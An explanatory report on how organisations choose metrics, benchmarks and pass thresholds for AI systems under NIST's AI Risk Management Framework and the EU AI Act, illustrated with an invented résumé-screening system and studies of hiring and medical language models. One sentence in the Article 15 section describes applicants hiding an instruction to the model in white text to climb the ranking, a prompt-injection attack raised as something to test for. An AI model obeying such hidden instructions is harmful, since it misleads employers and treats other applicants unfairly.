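# Choosing metrics and benchmark datasets to measure the impacts of AI systems under risk-management frameworks

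## Risks, impacts and the tests that inform them

AI risk management means identifying the harm an AI system might do, measuring how likely and how serious it is, reducing it, and watching for it once people use the system. Much of the difficulty is in measurement, because laws and guidance tell organisations to test their systems but mostly leave open what to measure, on which data, and what result is good enough. Testers therefore have to choose a metric (a rule that turns observations of a system into a number) and often a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), and if they choose badly, a harmful system can get an excellent score.

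### Risk, harm and impact

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. NIST also calls these consequences impacts, and they can be good or bad. Harms are the bad impacts, and they can affect individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment.

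CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but its scope is narrower. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks to the organisation itself. A lawsuit against an employer would count as harm under NIST's definition but not under the European one. An employer that measures only its own losses from a failure has therefore not assessed any of the risks the draft covers.

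Risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so an error count alone doesn't measure it. A rare error that deprives someone of a job may matter more than a common one that wastes a minute of a recruiter's time. When both likelihood and severity can be quantified, multiplying them gives the expected harm, but severity is often hard to quantify.

### Frameworks and laws

A risk-management framework sets out a cycle. The organisation identifies possible harms, measures the risk of each, and compares it with the level it will accept. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it by changing the system or the way people use it, then measures the risk that remains (the residual risk). After release, it keeps monitoring the system and repeats the cycle when it finds something new. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups this work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage)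 and advises testing before deployment and regularly afterwards. One reason to repeat the work is that some risks are latent at first and grow as a system or its surroundings change.

Neither NIST nor CEN-CENELEC's draft standard specifies how much risk is acceptable. NIST leaves "risk tolerance" to the organisation, guided by law and the customs of its sector. The draft standard would require companies that supply AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. In a test, the criterion is often a threshold, which is a metric value set beforehand that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. If someone sets the threshold after seeing the score, they may choose it to fit that score.

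NIST's framework is voluntary, and organisations can adopt all or part of it. Some laws, however, now impose requirements on AI used in hiring. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models at work, notes that the EU AI Act classes systems for recruitment and for filtering candidates as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, data, documentation and oversight. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion without a published, independent bias audit.

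The EU duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The new starting date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Among the voluntary texts, NIST is revising its framework, and the European draft went out for comment only in May 2026. A standard is not legally binding by itself, though the AI Act gives some European standards a legal role.

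### An invented example

Suppose an employer receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, and buys a screening system from a software company. The system compares each application with the job description, scores it, and shows the recruiters a ranked list. Recruiters can open any application, but they start at the top of the list, and they decide whom to interview. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it places the system on the market under its own name, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system.

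The hypothetical system could rank suitable applicants so low that nobody reads their applications. It could also select people from one group, such as women, less often than equally suitable people from another. Recruiters may also come to defer to the ranking, inviting whoever is at the top and no longer looking for mistakes. This does harm mainly when the ranking is wrong, because the employer was relying on recruiters to notice.

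The applicants bear most of this harm but never use the system. NIST warns in its framework that the people at risk are not always the users. A satisfaction survey of the recruiters would probably not reveal the harm, because they never see the applicants the system misses.

### What counts as a test

NIST's collective name for checking an AI system is TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. People often use the four words interchangeably. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on the subject separates them:

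- Evaluation is the broad term. It means determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria.
- Verification is evaluation against a specification: did the builders make what the client ordered?
- Validation is evaluation against the intended use: does the product do what this user needs?
- Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring a characteristic.

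The invented screening system might pass verification because it ranks every application within the time the contract allows, but fail validation because its lists do not help this employer find suitable people. Validation requires knowledge of the particular user and setting, which a provider selling to hundreds of employers may not have. The definitions of the four words are not final. NIST was still inviting comments on them when it published a draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026.

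Running a benchmark is a form of testing. For the invented system, one metric could be the share of suitable applicants that it shortlists. The benchmark could be a set of past applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, with that share as the score. The threshold would be the lowest share the employer will accept. Interviewing recruiters about how they use the list is also evaluation, though it yields no score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide to benchmark tests, describes automated benchmarks as one type of evaluation.

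### The model, the system and the system in use

A single product name can refer to the model, the system or the system in use, which are different things to measure. The model is the trained component, which takes in text and outputs text or a score. The system is the model and the software around it. In the invented example, that software extracts text from the applications, supplies the instructions, applies the ranking rule and produces the screen display. The system in use also includes the people, with their workload, habits and trust in or distrust of the list. NIST describes AI systems as complex at much the same levels, with problems at each level affecting the levels above. It also cautions that a system may work well in an evaluation but less well where people interact with it differently.

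Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested the first of these objects, the model, by checking whether it can pick the better-qualified of two candidates. This is hard to check with real résumés because nobody knows the right answer for certain, so they created pairs in which one candidate was better qualified by design. Starting from 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications of a job, then produced a stronger version by adding preferred qualifications or a weaker one by removing required ones. Of the nine models tested on such pairs, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and many of the others did worse. Castleman and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring. That seems right,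 because real applicants rarely differ so neatly, employers have to rank a whole pile of them, and the test doesn't include anything a recruiter does.

A medical experiment gives the clearest example of how much can change between a model and its use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being ill in short scenarios written with doctors. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home.

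When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in about 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants in those conversations named one in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, which was worse than the control group, most of whom used a search engine or went to a trusted website. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

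Information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. The models then offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not good at identifying the correct ones. Far stronger models have since replaced these 2024 ones, so the size of the gap may be quite different now. Bean and colleagues left open whether better models would narrow it. But even a perfect model works from what the user types, and the user still decides what to do with the answer.

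The people who use a hiring system can make its results worse or better. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 participants screened résumés with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. They chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or even-handed ones. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored that group too, up to 90% of the time. A test of people screening without the AI would therefore have shown no bias.

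Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found the opposite pattern at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a recommender system suggests candidates and recruiters decide whom to contact. They divided the selection rate of women by that of men, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the system's top recommendations, 0.85 for candidates whom recruiters contacted after consulting the recommendations, and 0.81 for candidates whom recruiters contacted without consulting them. Recruiters chose when to skip the recommendations, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may partly reflect different kinds of jobs.

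The two studies differ in more than their results. Wilson and colleagues studied race and gave participants four minutes to pick three of five candidates, whose names and memberships signalled their group. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender, and its recruiters can search well beyond the recommended list. Any of these differences might explain why one set of people copied the bias and the other reduced it. The employer in the invented example could not learn from a test of the model which set its own recruiters would resemble.

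### From an output to an effect on a person

In the invented example, the model affects applicants through a chain of events. It outputs a score for each application, and the system uses the scores to rank the applications. A recruiter then decides whether to invite or reject each applicant, with or without reading the application. The applicant gets an interview and perhaps a job, or hears nothing. Over many decisions these effects add up, and one group may find it harder to get work than another.

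An ordinary benchmark covers the start of this chain. It can show what score the model gives an application and, if the testers run the whole software, where the application lands on the list. These results are useful, and the test is easy to repeat. But if the system puts a suitable applicant at the bottom, only a recruiter who looks there can correct the mistake, and the test doesn't cover the recruiter's decision. It also can't show how that decision affects applicants, because nobody is waiting for an answer to the applications in a test set.

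Bean and colleagues tried to extend a benchmark through simulation, replacing their human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people found hard, with no relationship to the human scores for naming conditions and only a weak one for choosing care. A better simulator might match people more closely, but evaluators would have to check it against real people first.

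An evaluator can observe the decision only by watching people make it, either in an experiment or in a field test, which is a study of a system used by real people in realistic or real conditions. The effect on the applicant takes longer to observe, and even a company with excellent records may not have data on it. Kaya and Bogers had 27 months of Jobindex's logs, covering about 1.35 million contacts with candidates. The logs record whom recruiters contacted and how the candidates replied, if they did (71% did not), but Jobindex does not know whether employers hired them. The invented employer would know whom it hired, but it would not learn how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job, including the suitable people the system missed.

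## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks to be measured

The employer in the invented example cannot follow every effect of its screening system on applicants, so it has to choose which ones to measure. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, deals with that choice mainly in its MEASURE function, which has four categories and 22 subcategories. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, something the organisation should have done. Under MEASURE 2.11, for instance, it should have evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. NIST does not specify a fairness metric or a passing score anywhere in the function.

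NIST's Playbook, a voluntary online companion to the framework, gives more concrete advice, with suggested actions for each subcategory. Its chapter on this function, *Measure*, lists twelve suggestions for the first subcategory.

### How MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE connect

Most organisations would begin with MAP. They describe the system's purpose, users and setting, list its possible impacts, and estimate how likely and how large each one is. NIST suggests basing these estimates on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. Organisations also record their risk tolerance. By the end of MAP, they should know enough to make a first decision about whether to build or use the system.

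The organisation selects metrics in MEASURE for the risks listed in MAP, so an unlisted harm will probably go untested. Test planning also starts in MAP. MAP 2.3 covers experimental design, the choice of representative data, and construct validation, which means gathering evidence that a test measures the abstract property (the construct) it is supposed to measure.

In MANAGE, the organisation uses the results to decide whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead, to rank the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and to choose a response to the most serious ones. The fourth function, GOVERN, supplies the policies and responsibilities for the other three. NIST lets organisations carry out those three in any order once GOVERN is in place.

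### Choosing methods and metrics

Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations select metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks". Without this rule, a team might start with whatever is easiest to count. In the invented example, that could be processing speed, which the software logs automatically but hardly matters to an applicant.

The same subcategory requires organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. In the Playbook, NIST adds that they should justify each omission and record how they selected their metrics, including any they considered but did not use. Recording the unused metrics is one of the more useful suggestions, because it would let a reviewer notice if a team had misled readers by calculating five fairness metrics and reporting only the most flattering one. The record would work best if the team wrote it before seeing any results, but the suggestion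 doesn't specify when.

MEASURE 1.2 calls for regular checks on whether the metrics are still appropriate, using reports of errors and of effects on communities. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both, so a company can satisfy it with its own staff. The Playbook goes further, suggesting checks on whether testers have the independence, standing and resources to do the job, and whether their incentives encourage them to find problems.

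Organisations should also consult users, experts in the field and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This requirement is weak because an organisation willing to accept more risk can consult fewer people. The invented employer, for example, could decide not to consult any rejected applicants.

### Evaluating the system

MEASURE 2 is by far the largest category, with 13 subcategories. Many correspond to the characteristics of trustworthy AI that NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. The table pairs each subcategory with an example from the Playbook.

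| Subcategory | What the organisation should do | Example of a suggested action |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Document test sets, metrics and tools | Write data sheets for datasets |
| 2.2 | Protect human participants and make sure they represent the relevant population | Break results down by age, gender, ethnicity or disability |
| 2.3 | Measure performance in conditions similar to real use | Record how the test setting differs from the real one |
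| 2.4 | Monitor the system in operation | Compare live results with those from before release |
| 2.5 | Demonstrate validity and reliability, and document limits to generalisation | Report confidence intervals |
| 2.6 | Show that the system is safe, within risk tolerance and able to fail safely | Stress-test it under heavy load |
| 2.7 | Evaluate security and resilience | Time how long attackers need to bypass a safeguard |
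| 2.8 | Examine risks to transparency and accountability | Count how often people override the system |
| 2.9 | Explain the model and interpret its output in context | Test explanations on the people who will use them |
| 2.10 | Examine privacy risks | Quantify how easily someone could identify a person in the data |
| 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | Define an acceptable difference between groups |
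| 2.12 | Assess environmental impact | Estimate energy and water use |
| 2.13 | Evaluate the metrics and test processes themselves | Check whether they find errors that the team can then remove |

MEASURE 2.5 is especially relevant to benchmarks because a benchmark score comes from particular items in particular conditions. The organisation has to document how far the result may not apply to other items or conditions. If the invented provider tested its model on pairs of artificial résumés, as Castleman and colleagues did, it would have to state how that test differs from real hiring.

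Validity also depends on what the score represents. NIST's Playbook lists "hireability", fairness and honesty as concepts that nobody can observe directly. Developers instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the concept, and should demonstrate that it measures what they intend. Suppose the invented provider used past interview invitations as its proxy for suitability. A high score would mean that the system matches earlier recruiters' decisions, including any in which they overlooked suitable people.

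The review of metrics in MEASURE 2.13 guards against such mistakes. NIST acknowledges that the choice of metrics can look objective but reflect the biases of the people and organisations involved, and that metrics can oversimplify, be gamed or miss differences between groups. The Playbook suggests asking whether a metric identifies risks, whether users and affected communities find it acceptable, and whether a plain description would work better than an overly complex method. If applicants' complaints revealed a harm that the invented employer's scores had missed, the employer would need to change the metric to satisfy this subcategory, rather than repeat the same test more often.

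### Tracking risks and checking the measurements

Under MEASURE 3, organisations track risks over time, including ones they did not anticipate. The Playbook suggests comparing the system with simpler models and with people doing the same task. NIST acknowledges that human baselines are hard to establish because AI systems and people do tasks differently. Without one, though, the hypothetical employer couldn't tell whether the system had introduced a problem or reproduced one already present in the recruiters' decisions.

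MEASURE 3.2 covers risks for which no good metric exists. NIST suggests other sources of information for these risks, such as user research, ways for people to contest an output, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults. Organisations can then record how often a problem occurs and how severe it is, even without a benchmark.

Under MEASURE 3.3, users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the organisation should include this feedback in its evaluation metrics. The Playbook recommends measuring how many people know they can give feedback, as well as the number and type of appeals. Measuring awareness is sensible because a low number of appeals could mean that people are satisfied or that they don't know they can appeal. In the invented example, applicants who didn't know that software had ranked them would have no reason to appeal.

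MEASURE 4 covers whether measurement works where people use the system. Its three subcategories require organisations to connect their methods to that setting, to consult experts on whether the system performs consistently as intended, and to document improvements or declines in performance using consultations and field data. This overlaps with the review in 2.13 but gives more weight to evidence from people outside the testing team. For instance, recruiters might report that they read only the first ten names. A metric that counts the first fifty would then overstate how many applicants have a real chance.

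### One harm traced through the framework

One possible harm in the invented example is that the system ranks suitable women below equally suitable men. The figures below are also invented and do not account for chance variation.

In MAP, the employer describes the harm and estimates the risk. To estimate likelihood, it can look at similar systems, such as the one at Jobindex, which favoured men in its top recommendations. The severity is considerable, since an applicant whose application nobody reads has no chance of the job. The employer decides to tolerate a selection rate for women as low as 0.90 times the rate for men. It also notes that it bought the system from an outside provider. NIST warns that a developer's metrics may not match those of the organisation using the system, and that the developer may not disclose them. The employer therefore can't assume that the provider's accuracy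 figure covers this harm.

In MEASURE, the employer starts with this risk because it is among the most significant. Experienced recruiters who had no part in developing the system pick out 400 suitable applications from past years, half of them from women. The system places 120 of the 200 men (60%) and 96 of the 200 women (48%) in the part of the list that recruiters normally read. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.80, so the system fails.

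The employer records that it rejected one metric, the ratio among all applicants, because that ratio would also reflect differences in who applies. It also records that it cannot measure how well the people it turned away would have done in the job, and that the result may not hold for types of job missing from the 400 applications.

In MANAGE, the employer chooses among four responses NIST lists: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. Accepting it would breach the tolerance the employer has just set. A contract could transfer the legal costs to the provider, but the women would be no better off. The employer could avoid the risk by going back to screening by hand, and NIST asks organisations to consider alternatives without AI. But if recruiters working alone reached a ratio of only 0.75, the change would make the harm worse.

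So the employer asks for a correction. The provider finds that the system marks applicants down for employment gaps and removes that rule. In a repeat test, 110 women and 120 men reach the top part of the list, a ratio of 0.92, which passes. The employer documents the remaining difference as residual risk, keeps tracking the ratio after release, and prepares to switch the system off if the ratio drops too far. The employer still has to measure separately whether recruiters invite the women they now see.

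At this last stage, the employer should include residual risks to job applicants. Read literally, MANAGE 1.4 leaves applicants out, because it refers to risks to organisations that acquire a system and to its end users. But NIST recognises elsewhere that residual risk also affects other individuals and communities.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, applies it to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile covers twelve risks, including confabulation (false content that a system presents confidently) and harmful bias, and lists more than 200 suggested actions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It would be relevant to the invented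 screening system if the system used a language model to read applications.

Several of the actions make the MEASURE function stricter about evidence. Under MEASURE 2.5, organisations should avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. NIST gives the example of professional licensing exams designed for people. Passing one does not show that a model is valid or reliable in the profession. Under MEASURE 2.11, organisations that use bias benchmarks should document the benchmarks' limitations, including possible contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers were in the model's training data. A good score may then reflect memorisation.

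The Profile also goes further on 2.13. For each metric used before release, it recommends a measurement error model, which describes statistically how the score may differ from the property it represents. The model is meant to demonstrate construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that property. The original subcategory requires only that organisations evaluate how effective their metrics are, which they could do with much less rigour.

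NIST has a further reason to doubt that laboratory results for generative models will carry over to real use, since a model can respond differently to small changes in a prompt. One remedy is field testing, which can estimate how likely a harm is when it involves large groups of users. Another action, under Measure 1.1, is for the organisation to explain why it cannot measure a risk, for example because the technology doesn't exist or the organisation lacks the resources.

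A single organisation's tests cannot detect some effects of AI systems. NIST describes "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, she can apply to another, but this helps her less if they all use the same screening system. An employer could test its own copy thoroughly and still miss the problem, because it has no data on what happens to applicants elsewhere.

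The Profile also points out that harm implies someone is worse off than in some baseline situation, and people may disagree about the right baseline for a disparity between groups. NIST therefore highlights cases in which a person is worse off than they would be without any AI system. Harm is clear in those cases, but this approach would leave out a system that merely continued an existing inequality. In the invented example, the ratio of 0.80 fails the employer's threshold, but recruiters alone would do worse, so whether the system has harmed women depends on which baseline one accepts.

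### The revision

NIST is revising the framework. The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on NIST's website. In August 2026 the site still carried the 2023 text, with a note that a revised version was in progress, although some other websites had announced an "AI RMF 2.0". The Playbook will follow once the framework is finished.

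The consequences for measurement are uncertain. The instruction clearly affects GOVERN 3, which concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and probably also MAP 1.2, on the demographic diversity of the people who establish a system's context. But MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, and MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, do not use the terms in the instruction, so NIST could leave them as they are or rewrite them. Even if NIST dropped 2.11, employers would still have legal duties on discrimination, such as New York City's audit requirement for hiring tools.

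In autumn 2026, following an executive order, US agencies began to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". The new term includes ordinary systems such as the invented screening tool, and doesn't mean that a system is more intelligent than people. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a topic page that predates its current title, and it still lists the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

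### The lack of metrics and thresholds

An organisation can follow the whole framework and still set a lenient standard. If the invented employer had chosen a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.90, the original system, with a ratio of 0.80, would have passed, and the employer could have documented every step truthfully.

NIST says that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the context and the use. A limit suited to differences in hiring would be meaningless for a system that detects fraud or steers a vehicle. NIST also points out that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, so a compulsory metric might be a bad one. It concedes that a risk-management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where questions of risk tolerance remain unresolved.

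This is a good reason to leave out universal numbers, but a weaker one to leave out rules about how organisations set their own. NIST could ask organisations in every sector to set the threshold before the test and have someone outside the project approve it. The Playbook comes close by suggesting that organisations define acceptable limits and say what happens when a system exceeds them. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, condenses the Playbook's actions on measurement into four more direct recommendations. These still let the organisation decide where the limits lie.

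NIST's later work has become more detailed without imposing common scores. NIST has published separate material on metrics, benchmark tests and statistics. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon method as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, with four stages for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. Profiles for particular sectors could be more specific still. The framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

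The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and another, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing the impacts of AI systems. Like the NIST framework, neither standard sets a passing score for a hiring system. An outside auditor can certify an organisation's management process under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate does not show how any particular system performed on a test.

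Guidance from 2026 for bank examiners in the United States also avoids universal thresholds. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. For example, a basic program that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners can question a bank's choices, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary and doesn't require the hypothetical employer to show its records to anyone.

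## The testing duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes testing compulsory for high-risk AI systems, and public authorities can demand to see the results. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the software company in the invented example. The Act doesn't set a passing score for any system, so the provider must choose its own metrics and thresholds. It must do this before the test and justify the metrics in writing, while NIST can't require anyone to do either.

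### Which systems, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk. Besides hiring, the European Commission's *AI Act* overview mentions credit scoring and exam marking. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. An AI safety component of such a product is also high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment.

A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. The invented system scores individuals from their personal data, so it would almost certainly count as high-risk.

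The testing duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. Lawmakers postponed them through a regulation amending the Act because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Union signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, published it in the Official Journal on 24 July and brought it into force on 27 July. Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June, which may be why some accounts give a date in June.

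Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt. If the invented provider made its first sale in November 2027, it could apparently keep selling the same system to new customers without meeting the testing duties until it significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline. How much it matters will depend on what regulators consider a significant change in software that its makers update every few weeks.

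### Testing against limits set in advance

Under Article 9, testing is part of a wider risk management system. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It then reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. These probably include recruiters' deference to a ranking, which a different screen layout might reduce, but not the algorithmic monoculture that concerns NIST, in which many employers use the same system.

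Under paragraph 6 of the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers test to find the most suitable ways of reducing risk, and to make sure that the system works consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. A pass or fail result alone would not achieve the first aim. In the invented example, the failed test was useful because it led the provider to the rule on employment gaps, which the provider could then remove.

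Paragraph 7 allows tests in real-world conditions but does not require them. Paragraph 8 requires providers to test at suitable points during development and, in any event, before the system goes on sale or into service. Article 2(8), which Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces in its original wording, exempts research, testing and development before release from the Act, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Providers must still test the final system before selling it.

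Paragraph 8 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider therefore may not choose a threshold after seeing the score. But it doesn't have to register the threshold with anyone, so an authority investigating later would have to rely on the dates in the provider's own records.

The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". The phrase could mean a limit on a rate, such as the hypothetical employer's minimum ratio of 0.90. It could also mean that the provider must show, with a stated level of statistical confidence, that the system meets a limit.

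The choice between these readings can decide the result. The corrected system in the invented example had a ratio of 0.92, so it passes if the 0.90 threshold is a simple limit. But with only 400 applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.09, so the system would fail if the provider had to show with 95% confidence that the true ratio was at least 0.90. Passing that stricter test with the same measured ratio would take roughly 12,000 suitable applicants of each sex. Few providers could assemble such a test set, so a strict reading would push them towards looser thresholds or systems with a smaller gap.

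### The test data

Under Article 10, test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will assess, and take account of where and in what setting it will be used. If a provider had tested its hiring system only on applications for office jobs in Denmark, it would need other data before selling the system to hospitals in Spain. It could combine several datasets to meet the standard.

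The provider must also document where the data came from and how people labelled them, look for gaps, and state its assumptions about what the data measure. In the invented example, one assumption is that a recruiter's past judgement shows whether an applicant was suitable. The duty to state assumptions resembles NIST's advice on proxies, but NIST advises developers to show that a proxy works, while Article 10 explicitly requires only that providers state the assumption. The rules on test data apply even to providers that trained no model.

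Providers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or otherwise harm people's rights, health or safety. To do this, they often need to know which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, health, religion and certain other characteristics. The invented provider would therefore need special permission to compare ethnic groups, but it could compare men and women without it because sex is not one of these characteristics.

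Article 4a of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The European Union added the article in the 2026 amendment to replace a narrower provision in Article 10. Providers must control access to the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

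The amendment extended the permission to deployers, so the hypothetical employer could run its own test for ethnic bias, although Article 4a doesn't require it to. The permission already applies, so providers can start this work before the 2027 deadline. However, one condition is that providers may not pass the sensitive data to other parties or give them access to it. This could hinder independent testing because, read strictly, it would stop providers from showing the data to an outside auditor.

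### How accurate is "appropriate"?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

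For the invented system, a robustness test might check whether an applicant's rank changes when she saves the same CV in a different file format. A security test might check whether an applicant could reach the top of the list by hiding an instruction to the model in white text on a white page. If the system kept learning from recruiters' choices, the provider would also have to guard against feedback loops. Recruiters mostly choose people near the top of the list, so training on their choices could push the kind of applicant the system already ranks highly even higher.

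The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with bodies that specialise in measurement and benchmarking. This duty is weak because it has no deadline and Article 15 doesn't oblige providers to use any resulting benchmark.

The main criticism of Article 15 is that its central terms are vague. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, describes all three terms in its title as not clearly defined in the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on those two requirements. A provider whose system finds 85% of suitable applicants can't tell from the article whether that share is high enough, or whether it is the right measure of accuracy. The choice of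 measure depends on which errors matter most.

The Act can be defended on the same ground NIST gives for its own framework, that the right level of performance depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Even within hiring, a system that passes 300 of 1,000 applicants to recruiters can acceptably include more unsuitable applicants than one that passes on five.

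The Commission or the standards bodies could set a minimum accuracy, or at least a common method of measuring it, for each use in Annex III. Without either, "appropriate" accuracy for a hiring system means whatever the provider can justify and an authority or court later accepts.

### Reports and instructions for use

The provider records its tests in technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years after the system goes on sale and show to authorities on request. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include the test procedures and data, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Because all reports must be included, a provider that tested its system five times can't file only the best result. The documentation must also state how accurate the system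 is for the specific groups on whom customers will use it.

Point 4 of the annex requires a description of "the appropriateness of the performance metrics" for the particular system. This is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring evidence of construct validity, but the requirement is only one line long and gives no criteria for a good answer. The invented provider might write that accuracy is the usual metric in its industry, but an inspector would learn very little from that. The provider could give a better answer by explaining why it counts the suitable applicants who reach the part of the list that recruiters read, and admitting that this metric can't show whom the recruiters then invite.

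Small and mid-sized companies may provide the information in a simplified form, and the Commission must draw up a template for this. Depending on how much the template leaves out, inspectors may get less detail from the companies that have the fewest people to run tests.

The employer automatically receives the system's instructions for use, but not its technical documentation. In the instructions, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, but they need to give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Including group performance seems appropriate for any hiring system, but the provider makes the first decision. An employer that wants these figures would do well to ask for them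 in the contract.

### Trials on real applicants

A provider can meet all these duties with old or artificial job applications. To test an unreleased system on real job seekers, it must follow Articles 60 and 61. The European Union didn't postpone these rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Separate rules cover regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by an authority.

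The provider first writes a plan covering the trial's objectives, methods, population and duration. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a copy of the amended rules, it sends the plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the trial as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The provider then registers the trial in an EU database. The trial may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority. Qualified people must oversee the trial and be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

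Participants must give informed consent in advance. Under Article 61, they may refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and the provider must tell them how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The provider dates and documents each consent and gives the participant a copy.

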